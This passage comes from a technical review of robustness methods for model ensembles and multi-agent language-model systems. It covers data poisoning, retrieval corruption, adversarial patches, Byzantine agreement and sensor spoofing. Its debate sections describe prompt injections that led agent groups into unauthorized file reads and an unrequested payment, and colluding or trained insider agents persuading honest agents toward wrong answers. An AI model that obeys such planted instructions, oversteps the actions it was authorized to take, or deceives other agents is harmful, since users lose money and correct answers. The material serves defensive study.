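| ImageNet, noisy images | 3 | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet, consistency under noise | 3 | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |

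Extra computation alone does not explain these gains. When Horváth and colleagues gave a single CIFAR-10 network as many evaluations as the ensemble by sampling more noise, it improved only slightly at most radii. But training one network better added more than grouping did, raising the radius by 32% in the first two rows.

The standard procedure uses 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so certifying one image with ten networks takes a million evaluations. Horváth and colleagues reduced this by stopping early when a few copies are enough to decide the result, and by skipping the last five networks when the first five agree. Together, these changes made certification up to 67 times faster with no loss of certified accuracy. Skipping networks when the others agree is cross-verification in the strict sense, but here it saves time without adding robustness.

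Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, trained five networks with different amounts of noise to make them more diverse. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, a single smoothed network had certified accuracy of 15% at a radius of 1.0. An earlier weighted ensemble had 20%, and the best version of CEAR had 25%, but that version gave all five networks the same amount of noise. The ensembles took about five times as long to run as the single network. Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 97% of the time against one network. However, they made each perturbation for only one member, so the 46% measures transfer, not resistance to a joint attack.

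The certified gain is real, but it is measured against a low baseline. In 2021, Horváth and colleagues had already reached 36% at that radius with a single network trained for consistency, using the same design and the same $\sigma$.

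## Checkers that the attacker cannot all reach

Groups of models do much better when the attacker can corrupt only some of what they receive. Suppose each of 50 models reads a different document, and the attacker can plant at most five of the documents. At least 45 models then give the same answers as they would without an attack, whatever the planted documents say. This example meets the bounded-corruption condition, which is that the attacker can corrupt at most $r$ of the inputs, sources or agents.

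This condition fails when the same doctored image is sent to 50 classifiers, because the attack reaches all of them. The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change the image, but not how many classifiers the change affects. A designer who wants this kind of guarantee therefore has to know how many votes the attacker can change with one action.

### How many votes the attacker must change

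Suppose 50 isolated votes give 34 to the leading answer, 12 to the runner-up and 4 to other answers. The attacker does most harm by moving votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, because each one narrows the lead by two. After $r$ such changes, the leading answer still wins if

$$34 - r > 12 + r$$

With ten corrupted votes, the result is 24 against 22 and the answer stands. With eleven, it is a tie at 23. In general, an answer with $n_1$ votes survives any $r$ corrupted votes if the runner-up has $n_2$ votes and

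$$r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

A fixed rule for ties can let the system tolerate one more corrupted vote. If ties go to the label with the lower number, the answer survives eleven corrupted votes when its own label has the lower number, and ten otherwise. An attacker who can only add votes narrows the lead by just one each time and would need 22 to force a tie.

This bound holds even if the models do not fail independently or are identical. It does not show that the leading answer is right, so certified accuracy counts only the test inputs on which the leading answer is correct and its lead is large enough.

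### Separate training data

An attacker can also interfere before a model is in use by adding harmful examples to its training data, which is called data poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against this by dividing the training data into parts, training one network on each part and taking a vote. Each example's contents alone determine its part. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one part and at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

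The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed training examples that the vote provably withstands on at least half of the test images:

| Collection | Networks | Accuracy of a typical network | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
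| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more networks allows a larger lead in the vote, but each network then learns from fewer examples. On MNIST, 3,000 networks learn from about 20 images each and are wrong half the time, but their errors are scattered enough that the vote is right on 93% of images. Compared with ordinary training, the vote loses much more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and it protects against nine changes among 50,000 training images.

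If the attacker can change only the labels, each network can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and then from the labels in its own part. With 1,000 networks, this method reached 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed training labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can also alter the images, because every network learns from all of them.

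*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to think that dividing the data is close to the best possible defence. If its conjecture about the limits of learning from poisoned data is true, and the networks learn as efficiently as possible, then the amount of poison this method can withstand is within a constant factor of the most that any defence could.

The separation holds only during training. An adversarial perturbation in a test image reaches every network, and the certificate does not cover it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that a model learns to respond to a trigger pattern, then adds that pattern to an input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate covers such attacks only if the trigger would not work without the poisoned training data.

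### Separate documents

Many language-model systems search for relevant passages and give them to the model along with the question. If the model reads ten passages together, an instruction hidden in one of them can override the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that prevents this by having the model answer the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, and then combining the answers.

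For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote, with one vote per retrieved passage. A planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the top ten, leaving nine genuine votes and one from the attacker. The tester certifies the answer if it leads by more than one vote among the nine genuine votes.

For free-text answers, RobustRAG counts keywords, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" would count as different answers in a vote. Each of the ten answers can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. The model then writes a final answer from the most common keywords without seeing the passages again. To certify a question, the tester works out which sets of keywords the model could receive under attack, generates the final answer for each set and checks that they are all correct.

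Xiang and colleagues tested this with one malicious passage in ten, on 100 questions from each collection. With Mistral-7B, certified accuracy was 71% and clean accuracy was 81% on multiple-choice questions about recent news. For short written answers, the keyword method reached 38% certified and 71% clean accuracy. Its accuracy against two existing attacks was much higher than its certified accuracy. When a planted passage contained malicious instructions, the ordinary system answered 5% of the short-answer questions correctly, and RobustRAG answered 72% correctly. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system. Its certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

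The guarantee comes from keeping the passages separate, not from differences between models, since all ten answers come from the same model. But an attacker who publishes the same falsehood on four websites, or edits one page that three others copy, may control four votes. Xiang and colleagues expect few malicious passages because an attacker is unlikely to take over most of the top results of a trusted search engine. That is plausible for popular topics but less so for obscure ones, which may have only a few pages.

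Grouping the passages can also weaken the separation. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a defence, samples groups of three from the eight passages that the search returns. One malicious passage appears in about three-eighths of the groups on average, so the PRA-RAG certificate has to allow for each malicious passage corrupting more than one group.

### Masked copies of one image

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on an object controls every pixel inside the patch but none outside it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use this limit to protect a single classifier. They cover part of the image with a mask and choose 36 mask positions so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The system then works as follows:

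1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 new predictions match the label from the first mask, return that label.
3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, as the certificate requires, no patch of the expected size can produce a wrong answer. A wrong label cannot be unanimous in step 1, because at least one mask hides the patch and the classifier then predicts the right label. A wrong label cannot pass step 2 either, because one of the second masks hides the patch. If the majority label is wrong, the prediction under the first mask that hides the patch differs from it. All the second-round predictions for that mask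 are correct, so step 2 returns the right label.

The correct label can therefore win with a single vote out of 36, which could not happen under a rule that required a vote margin. A majority vote would often fail here because a small patch stays visible under most of the masks. This is cross-verification in the strict sense, and the robustness comes from comparing predictions. But the system compares one model's predictions on different views of an image, so it needs no second model.

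On ImageNet, the system had 83.9% clean accuracy, less than a point below the undefended classifier. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. On a sample of 500 images, it certified 63.2% against one such patch, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. With 36 masks, the system took about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds and certified 44.3%. Four years later, *CertMask* (2025) still used PatchCleanser as the state-of-the-art baseline.

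The certificate is useful only if the classifier can correctly classify masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the original method to two networks trained on German traffic signs and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images, because the networks often misclassified masked signs. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

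PatchCleanser's guarantee also holds only if the patch is no larger than the designer expected. No mask position can remove a faint perturbation spread over the whole image, such as PGD produces.

### Agreement among agents that may lie

When agents exchange messages, a malicious agent can tell different agents different things. Computer scientists study this as the Byzantine generals problem, in which several generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Without unforgeable signatures, the group needs at least $3t + 1$ members to withstand $t$ traitors, so three members cannot withstand even one. If the leader tells a general to attack, and the third member reports that the leader said to retreat, the general cannot tell whether the leader or the third member is lying.

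In *IBGP*, Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025) require a solution to guarantee that all honest agents take the same action, and that if they all start with the same proposal, they act on that proposal. Neither requirement concerns whether the action is right, so if one misleading document convinces every honest agent of a falsehood, a perfect protocol will make them all act on it.

Mao and colleagues also relax the problem for tasks that need only some of the agents, such as a hunt that takes at least $k$ predators. At least $k$ of the agents that proposed to act must do so, or none may. The protocol repeats an exchange of yes-or-no messages for a random number of rounds, and the attacker can cause a failure only by guessing which round is the last. If the number of rounds is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, the chance of failure is at most 5%. They report that the protocol tolerates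 up to half of the agents being malicious, compared with a third for full agreement. It requires a source of randomness that the attacker can neither predict nor control.

Language-model agents do not fully meet these assumptions. Mao and colleagues suggest putting the protocol in each agent's prompt and counting any agent that misunderstands it as malicious. The guarantee then holds only if few agents misunderstand the protocol, but agents built on the same model are likely to misunderstand the same instruction. The theory also assumes that honest agents stay honest whatever messages they receive. But an agent that reads free text may follow an instruction hidden in it, so one malicious agent can make others malicious. Restricting messages to yes or no reduces this risk, but prevents agents from explaining their reasons to one another.

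### Vehicles that compare what they see

In collaborative perception, self-driving vehicles share sensor data so that each can see past obstacles and beyond its own range, but a malicious vehicle can send false data. *CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues) has each vehicle use its own sensors as a reference. The vehicle makes one map of its surroundings from its own data and another that also includes data from half of the other vehicles. If the two maps differ too much, that half must contain an attacker, so the vehicle splits it again and repeats the test until it has found the attackers or has enough trustworthy partners. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to object detection and added a threshold that adjusts as conditions change.

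They tested both tasks on simulated traffic, using PGD for the attacks. In the table, the map score measures how much the predicted map overlaps the true one, and the detection score is higher when the model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Map score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles honest | 40.5 | 81.8 |
| Under attack, with the check | 39.3 | 80.4 |
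| One vehicle using only its own sensors | 37.1 | 64.1 |
| Under attack, without the check | 14.3 | 44.2 |

Under attack, the check preserved about 92% of the benefit of sharing data for detecting objects, but only about two-thirds for the maps. The attacker had full knowledge of the perception model and complete control of the malicious vehicles, but the attack aimed only to make the victim's final output as wrong as possible. It did not adapt to the defence by trying to keep the two maps similar enough to pass the check. An adaptive attacker might erase one pedestrian and leave the rest of the map alone. Objects that the victim cannot see are especially good targets, because honest vehicles are also expected to add information there.

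Hu and colleagues put the test's rates of false alarms and missed attackers below 5% each, but do not support this with a table of detection rates. They also give a bound on the chance of misclassifying a vehicle:

$$(\alpha + \beta)\, m\, \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two error rates, $m$ is the number of malicious vehicles and $n$ is the total number of vehicles. They conclude that with 100 vehicles, ten of them malicious, the chance of an error stays below about 2% if the two rates add up to less than 1%, but their formula gives 70%. With rates of 5% each, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

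Each vehicle has its own sensors, so an attacker who controls only some of the vehicles is making a true partial attack. But the vehicles all look at the same road, so a deceptive object placed there could mislead every vehicle that sees it, and their maps would then agree on the error.

### One object in front of two sensors

A single vehicle often combines a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The two work on different physical principles, so designers have assumed that an attacker could not deceive both at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* that one 3D-printed object can deceive both. They used optimisation to find a shape that misleads the processing of both the camera image and the laser measurements. Systems that combined the two sensors failed to detect such objects more than 90% of the time, and in simulation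 a vehicle running a widely used driving system crashed into the object in every trial.

The sensors were separate devices, but both measured the same object. The attacker could therefore change both inputs by changing the object's shape, without tampering with either sensor. This physical shared-input attack undermines the assumption that a different kind of sensor gives an independent check.

Later work found that an attacker may need to deceive only one sensor. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks that insert false points into LiDAR data. Earlier attacks of this kind failed against systems that also used a camera, which is some evidence that the second sensor helps. The researchers then placed the false points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. A consistency check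 protects only the facts that both sensors measure well, and a camera measures distance poorly. The camera still detected an object in the right direction, so the two sensors appeared to agree. All eight perception systems tested were vulnerable.

### Scoring agents by their record

When more than half of a group may be malicious, an unweighted vote offers no protection. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, instead give each agent a weight that depends on its past performance. After each question, a judge model gives the group's answer a reward $r_t$ between −1 and 1 and estimates how much agent $i$ contributed to it, $c_i$. The agent's credibility then changes from $w_i$ to

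$$w_i\left(1 + \eta\, c_i\, r_t\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the scores move. Two honest agents with credibility 0.9 would outweigh three malicious ones with credibility 0.2, by 1.8 to 0.6. But if the malicious agents had answered honestly until then and also reached 0.9, they would win by 2.7 to 1.8. The method therefore has no guarantee like the vote-margin bound, because an attacker can earn credibility before using it.

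Ebrahimi and colleagues tested groups of two honest agents and three told to introduce subtle errors. They compared a coordinating model that used credibility scores with the same model working without them. On school mathematics problems, the scores raised the accuracy of agents built on Qwen2.5 by 10.5 percentage points, to 75.5%. The paper's summary reports gains of 6 to 30 points across all tasks and models, but its detailed results range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51.

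A plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring on the school mathematics problems, even though most of the agents were malicious. Some of the malicious agents had switched to the correct answer after talking to honest ones. This suggests they were weak attackers, and more persistent ones could well produce different results.

The judge is also a single point of failure. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model as judge, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 54%. The judge reads the agents' conversation to estimate their contributions, so a malicious agent could write text intended to influence the scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a sufficiently capable judge is available, giving it the task directly may be more effective.

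## Language models that read and revise one another's answers

RobustRAG can guarantee some of its answers because it runs the model separately on each passage, so a planted passage changes only one of the ten responses. In debate, each agent reads what the others have written, so one corrupted answer can influence all of them, and an attack can change more votes than the number of agents it directly corrupts. But an agent misled by an attack may also read a better answer and correct its own.

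### How a debate works

A typical debate has these steps:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasons, then gives a new answer. The agents may repeat this step for several rounds.
3. The system combines the final answers into one, either by a majority vote or by passing them to another model, called the orchestrator, which decides.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, a set of security tests for debates, write the second step as

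$$\rho_i^{(r)} = A_i\left(q,\ \{\rho_j^{(r-1)}\}_{j\neq i},\ W\right)$$

leaving aside any special instructions to an agent. Here $q$ is the question, $W$ is the collection of documents and tools that the agents can use, and $\rho_i^{(r)}$ is the response of agent $i$ after round $r$. An attacker can interfere with the question, with the documents and tools, or with the other agents' responses. A perturbed question reaches every agent, so it is a shared-input attack. Corrupting some of the documents or agents is a partial attack, at least until the agents start to read one another's answers.

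Reading other answers can correct an error or spread one. Suppose a share $p$ of the agents is right before a round. Each wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability $c$, and each right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability $s$. After the round, the share that is right is

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)\,c$$

The round helps only if $(1-p)c$ is larger than $ps$. When 80% of the agents are right, the correction rate $c$ must be more than four times the corruption rate $s$. With $c = 0.3$ and $s = 0.05$, the share of agents that are right rises to 82%. If an attacker lowers $c$ to 0.1 and raises $s$ to 0.2, it falls to 66%. A group of accurate agents therefore has more to lose than gain from discussion, unless its members are good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

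### Perturbed questions

*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of language models on mathematics questions that contained noise. Some questions had random punctuation marks inserted at one of three intensities. Others had real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories, or typing errors that an earlier attack had placed in important words. The tests covered six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and four collections of questions, from school arithmetic to competition problems.

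For each question, Alavi and colleagues drew 25 answers from one model and took a majority vote among one to 25 of them. Average accuracy across all conditions rose from 65.8% with one answer to 77.4% with 25. Most of the increase came between one and five answers, and accuracy rose little after ten.

Accuracy rose on clean questions too, so the gap between clean and noisy questions persisted. The Wikipedia misspellings lowered accuracy the most, by about 8 percentage points across group sizes. Even with 25 answers, their attack success rate usually stayed above 10%. With five answers, most models did almost as well on questions with light punctuation noise as on clean ones.

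As the number of answers grew, the attack success rate fell on school problems but hardly moved on harder competition problems. The rates for hard questions may be too high because the printed formula also counts errors on questions that the group had already got wrong without noise.

Taking a majority vote over more samples improves accuracy only on questions that each sample is more likely to get right than wrong. If each of 25 samples has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If a misspelling lowers that chance to 40% and the wrong samples all give the same answer, the majority is right only about 15% of the time.

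This study tests voting and provides little evidence about debate, because the agents never read one another's answers. The agents were also samples of one model, so they shared its weaknesses. Alavi and colleagues fixed the noise in advance and did not aim it at the group. An adaptive attacker would look for misspellings that push the model below the halfway point, and the vote would then favour the attacker. Whether discussion adds anything to a vote is a separate question, even without an attacker.

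### Harmful requests

A user who wants a harmful answer can send the same request to every agent in the group. Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, tested pairs of models on 100 requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models. The researchers also told some of the models to be harmful and others to be harmless, so several pairs started with one model that had been told to be harmful.

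They scored each answer with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is offensive. The table gives average scores before the discussion and after two rounds of it:

| Model | Partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored Llama-2, harmful | None, revises its own answer | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Uncensored Llama-2, harmful | The same model, also harmful | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Uncensored Llama-2, harmful | Llama-2 chat model, harmless | 0.62 | 0.43 |
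| Llama-2 chat model, harmless | Uncensored Llama-2, harmful | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-003, neutral | The same model, harmful | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| text-davinci-003, harmful | The same model, neutral | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Discussion with a harmless partner improved the harmful Llama-2 model by about 0.1 more than self-revision did. The added benefit came from the partner being harmless, since a second harmful model gave almost no advantage over self-revision. For the basic Llama-2 model, which had no harmful instructions, even a harmless partner gave no clear advantage over self-revision.

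The harmless chat model's answers became more offensive after it read the harmful model's. Letting the chat model answer alone would have produced the least offensive answers. In the text-davinci-003 pair, both models' answers became more offensive, and the neutral model's changed the most.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models refuse such requests far more reliably. When Liu and colleagues sent harmful requests to a group of agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, only 2.4% succeeded, compared with about 2.7% for a single agent. With so few successes, the difference is too small to credit to the debate.

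### Poisoned documents and unauthorized actions

Most MADBench tests concern material that the agents read while working on a task. The standard setup has five GPT-4o agents, a GPT-4o orchestrator and one round of discussion. The agents can search and read, but only the orchestrator can change a file, send an email or move money.

To compare the group with a single agent, Liu and colleagues use an amplification factor:

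$$\mathrm{AF} = \frac{\text{rate of harm in the group}}{\text{rate of harm with one agent}}$$

The harm may be a wrong answer or an unauthorized action. The group reduces the effect of the attack if the factor is below one and increases it if the factor is above one.

When the attacker planted false documents in the collections that three of the five agents searched, the factor for wrong answers was 0.74. The attack still turned 60% of the group's correct answers wrong, compared with about 82% of the single agent's. When the false information was in the descriptions of the agents' tools, the factor was 0.87 and 49% of the answers turned wrong.

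The comparison with poisoned documents favours the group, because two of its five agents searched clean collections while the single agent had only a poisoned one. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the clean documents, which would also help a single agent that could search several collections.

In one example, the orchestrator corrected the group's answer after discussion among the agents had failed to. Five agents had to name the American experimental physicist who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The three with poisoned documents answered John Clarke, and the two with clean documents correctly answered John Clauser. No agent changed its answer after reading the others'. The orchestrator then compared the evidence and chose Clauser, although a majority vote would have returned Clarke.

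The group did worse than a single agent when agents could act. Liu and colleagues tested agents on 56 tasks in simulated office, travel and banking software, and planted instructions in a file that the agents had to read. With instructions to perform an unauthorized read, 96% of the group's runs included an unauthorized action, compared with 50% of the single agent's. With instructions to make an unauthorized change, such as a payment, the figures were 79% and 64%.

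Much of the increase in unauthorized reading could occur without any persuasion. A run counts as a failure if even one agent reads a forbidden file, and the group has five agents that might do so. If each did it independently half the time, at least one would do it in

$$1 - 0.5^5 = 97\%$$

of runs, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Adding agents with access to the same files gives the attacker more chances to succeed, whatever the agents say to one another.

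Persuasion did play a part in a banking task. The user had asked only for a change of address. The planted instruction led the agents to read an unrelated bill, which contained an ordinary request for payment of 98.70. At first, two of the five agents recommended paying it. One called the bill unrelated, another thought it might matter, and the fifth recommended only the change of address. After one round of discussion, all five recommended the change of address and the payment, and the orchestrator sent the money. The single agent read the same bill but changed only the address.

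These results suggest a difference between answers and actions. A question has one answer, so a false answer has to replace the true one, which gives the orchestrator a reason to compare the evidence for each. A payment can be added to the task without replacing anything, and an agent that has overlooked it may even treat it as a missing step when another agent mentions it.

The group also took unauthorized actions on questions that required no action. When given poisoned documents designed to cause wrong answers, it did so in 36% of runs, while the single agent never did. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as the orchestrator saving its answer in a file that nobody had requested. But they show that a group can answer correctly and still do something the user did not authorize, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

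### Participants that argue for a wrong answer

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in which one of three agents always defended a wrong answer. The agents debated for three rounds and then took a majority vote. The tests used five models and four collections of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Accuracy was between 10 and almost 40 percentage points lower than in debates among honest agents.

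Part of such a fall would happen even if nobody read the adversary's arguments. If three honest agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If one of them is replaced with an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both remaining honest agents are, which happens 49% of the time. The loss is smaller when the honest agents tend to be right on the same questions.

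To measure persuasion, Amayuelas and colleagues compared the votes before and after the discussion. Groups of agents using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, lost between 20 and 30 points and agreed with the adversary more as the discussion went on. For GPT-4o, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and the agents moved away from the adversary's answer. The adversary's arguments therefore caused much of the damage to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4o.

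Agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not go back to the right one, even in debates of up to nine rounds. Groups of up to six agents were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. A warning that one participant might be dishonest helped some models but not others.

Liu and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which up to three of the five agents were malicious. The table gives the share of correct answers that the attack turned wrong, with GPT-4o in every role:

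| Malicious agents out of five | All argue for the same wrong answer | Each chooses its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

Three malicious agents that agree on a wrong answer would win every majority vote among five agents. In this experiment, they succeeded on only 28.3% of the questions (15 of 53), and on 5.7% when they instead sent different answers to different members of the group. Two or three rounds of discussion gave much the same results as one.

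At most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one during the discussion. But an honest agent can become less sure of the right answer, which weakens the case for it. In one debate about the highest-grossing film, both honest agents began with the correct title, *Avatar*, and ended by calling the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. The orchestrator then chose the three colluders' answer.

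Newer models resisted the attack much better. With three colluders, the share of answers that the attack turned wrong fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. The GPT-6 Astra figure is two answers out of 61 and may include some ordinary variation between runs, because GPT-4o groups changed 1.9% to 3.8% of their correct answers even when the malicious agents had a different goal.

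Robust accuracy on the 100 questions was 38% with GPT-4o and 59% with GPT-6 Astra, counting questions the group got wrong without an attack as wrong under attack too. Accuracy without an attack was 53% with GPT-4o and 61% with GPT-6 Astra. Most of the improvement in robust accuracy therefore came from better resistance to the attack, and the rest from higher accuracy without one.

Several differences may explain why one adversary did so much damage in Amayuelas and colleagues' multiple-choice debates while three often failed in MADBench. The most important is probably the final step, where MADBench's orchestrator can overrule a majority whose evidence is poor. MADBench agents could also search documents, so honest agents could check claims, while agents in the multiple-choice debates had only their own knowledge and the other agents' arguments. Finally, one study measures the fall in accuracy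 over all questions, and the other measures the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra also has more than one possible cause, because Liu and colleagues changed the model for the honest agents, the malicious agents and the orchestrator all at once. GPT-6 Astra may be better at recognising a false argument, but it may also be less willing to make one convincingly. A test that changed the model only for the honest agents and the orchestrator would separate these explanations.

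Relying on an orchestrator also creates a new target. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker control the orchestrator, the attack succeeded on every question, whatever the five agents concluded.

### An insider trained to persuade

The malicious agents in MADBench followed instructions but had not been trained to win debates. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested an insider that had been. It joined three honest agents for three rounds of debate on 400 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers ran the set of questions three times. The honest agents used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and the insider used a model less than half that size.

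The insider reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. The strongest earlier attack reduced it to 42.8%, and a version of Amayuelas and colleagues' attack reduced it to 57.8%. Ju and colleagues counted only the honest agents' answers, so the whole loss came from honest agents ending the debate with wrong answers, not from the insider's vote.

A separate language model read the transcripts and tried to identify the insider. It succeeded in 13.0% of the debates. In debates with no insider, it accused an honest agent 20.5% of the time, so an accusation was poor evidence of an attack.

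Ju and colleagues then tried three methods that filter the messages an agent receives, and also trained the honest agents on examples of the attack. This is adversarial training applied to arguments. The training taught each agent to prefer replies that agreed with the answer it had given in a debate on the same question without the insider. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy:

| Protection | Without the insider | With the insider |
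|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Best of the three filters | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Training an agent to keep its answer might also prevent honest agents from correcting it. The results show no sign of this, since accuracy without the insider rose slightly. This may be because the agent was trained to give the answer it reached in a debate among honest agents, which already included any useful corrections.

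The trained agents also resisted the strongest earlier attack, with 68.1% accuracy, although their training had not included it, which is good evidence that they learned more than how to recognise one opponent. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against the trained agents, so the 68.8% measures robustness to an attack made for the undefended group. Many image ensembles looked strong at the same stage of testing. The protection also came from changing the individual agents, not from comparing their answers more.

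In a second experiment, the insider's effect depended on which agents it could reach. The agents played a game in which they tried to agree on a number. When all the agents could exchange messages, the insider reduced the success rate of three honest agents from 45.8% to 14.0%. In networks where it could message only one agent, it had no real effect. Restricting communication therefore limits the spread of bad arguments, but also of good ones. The attack's success also depends on the model, since it failed against agents built on Gemma-3-12B, one of the other models tested.

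### Advice from colleagues

Many systems have one agent that decides after consulting others. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, tested this arrangement with calculations such as the pressure loss in a water pipe. A leader agent had to find the answer, and an adviser tried to make it accept a wrong one. In the pipe problem, the adviser proposed 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32.

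With GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, the leader accepted the wrong answer in 43.3% of trials when its instructions warned about misleading advice, and in every trial when they didn't. Leaders that used GPT-4o or o3-mini, another OpenAI model, never accepted it in about 30 trials each, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 12%.

As the leader, GPT-4o never accepted the adviser's wrong answer, but it found the correct answer in only 62% of trials. Measuring only how often the adviser misled the leader would have missed the failures in the other 38%.

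When one adviser was honest and the other misleading, the order in which they spoke mattered. The misleading adviser never succeeded when it spoke second, but it succeeded in 30% of trials when it spoke first. The first answer probably gives the leader a starting point that later speakers find hard to change. A designer can put a trusted agent first, but needs to know which agent to trust before doing so.

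More advisers did not reliably make the system safer. Groups with five or six advisers often reached no decision within the time allowed. Even groups with only honest advisers sometimes failed to decide, apparently because the warning led the leader to keep looking for a dishonest one. The leader also accepted a wrong result in half of the trials when that result looked like a rounded version of the right one, though it usually rejected an obvious mistake in a matrix calculation.

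A verifier can do better if it has a source of information that the attacker does not control. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025), a group of assistant agents advised an AI doctor on 50 clinical questions. When the assistants colluded, they got the doctor to make a harmful recommendation in up to 100% of cases. A verifier agent that checked each decision against clinical guidelines restored accuracy to 100%.

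The guidelines probably matter more here than the extra agent, because a verifier that read only the assistants' arguments could be misled by the same false consensus as the doctor. This defence works only where the guidelines cover the question and the attacker can change neither the guidelines nor the verifier's instructions. Even with no errors on 50 questions, the true error rate could be about 6%.

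### When agents leave the checking to others

Agents can reinforce one another's errors even without an attacker. In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026) compared panels of up to eight language models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 machine learning conference submissions. The eight models' pooled reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised. The models agreed more in the later stages of review, which included a discussion, but their shared errors persisted. None of the six remedies tested, which included more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

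Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes one paper from this research that a conference had rejected. All nine adjudicating language models recommended accepting it after reading reviews by other models, but a majority agreed with the conference after reading the human reviews instead. Across all the papers, the nine unanimously contradicted the conference's decision 11.2% of the time after reading AI reviews and 5.8% of the time after reading human ones. These rates measure disagreement rather than error, since the conference's decision is not always right. They do show that a unanimous verdict can depend heavily on what the models have read.

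A team may also check less than a single agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software task either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for the program to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

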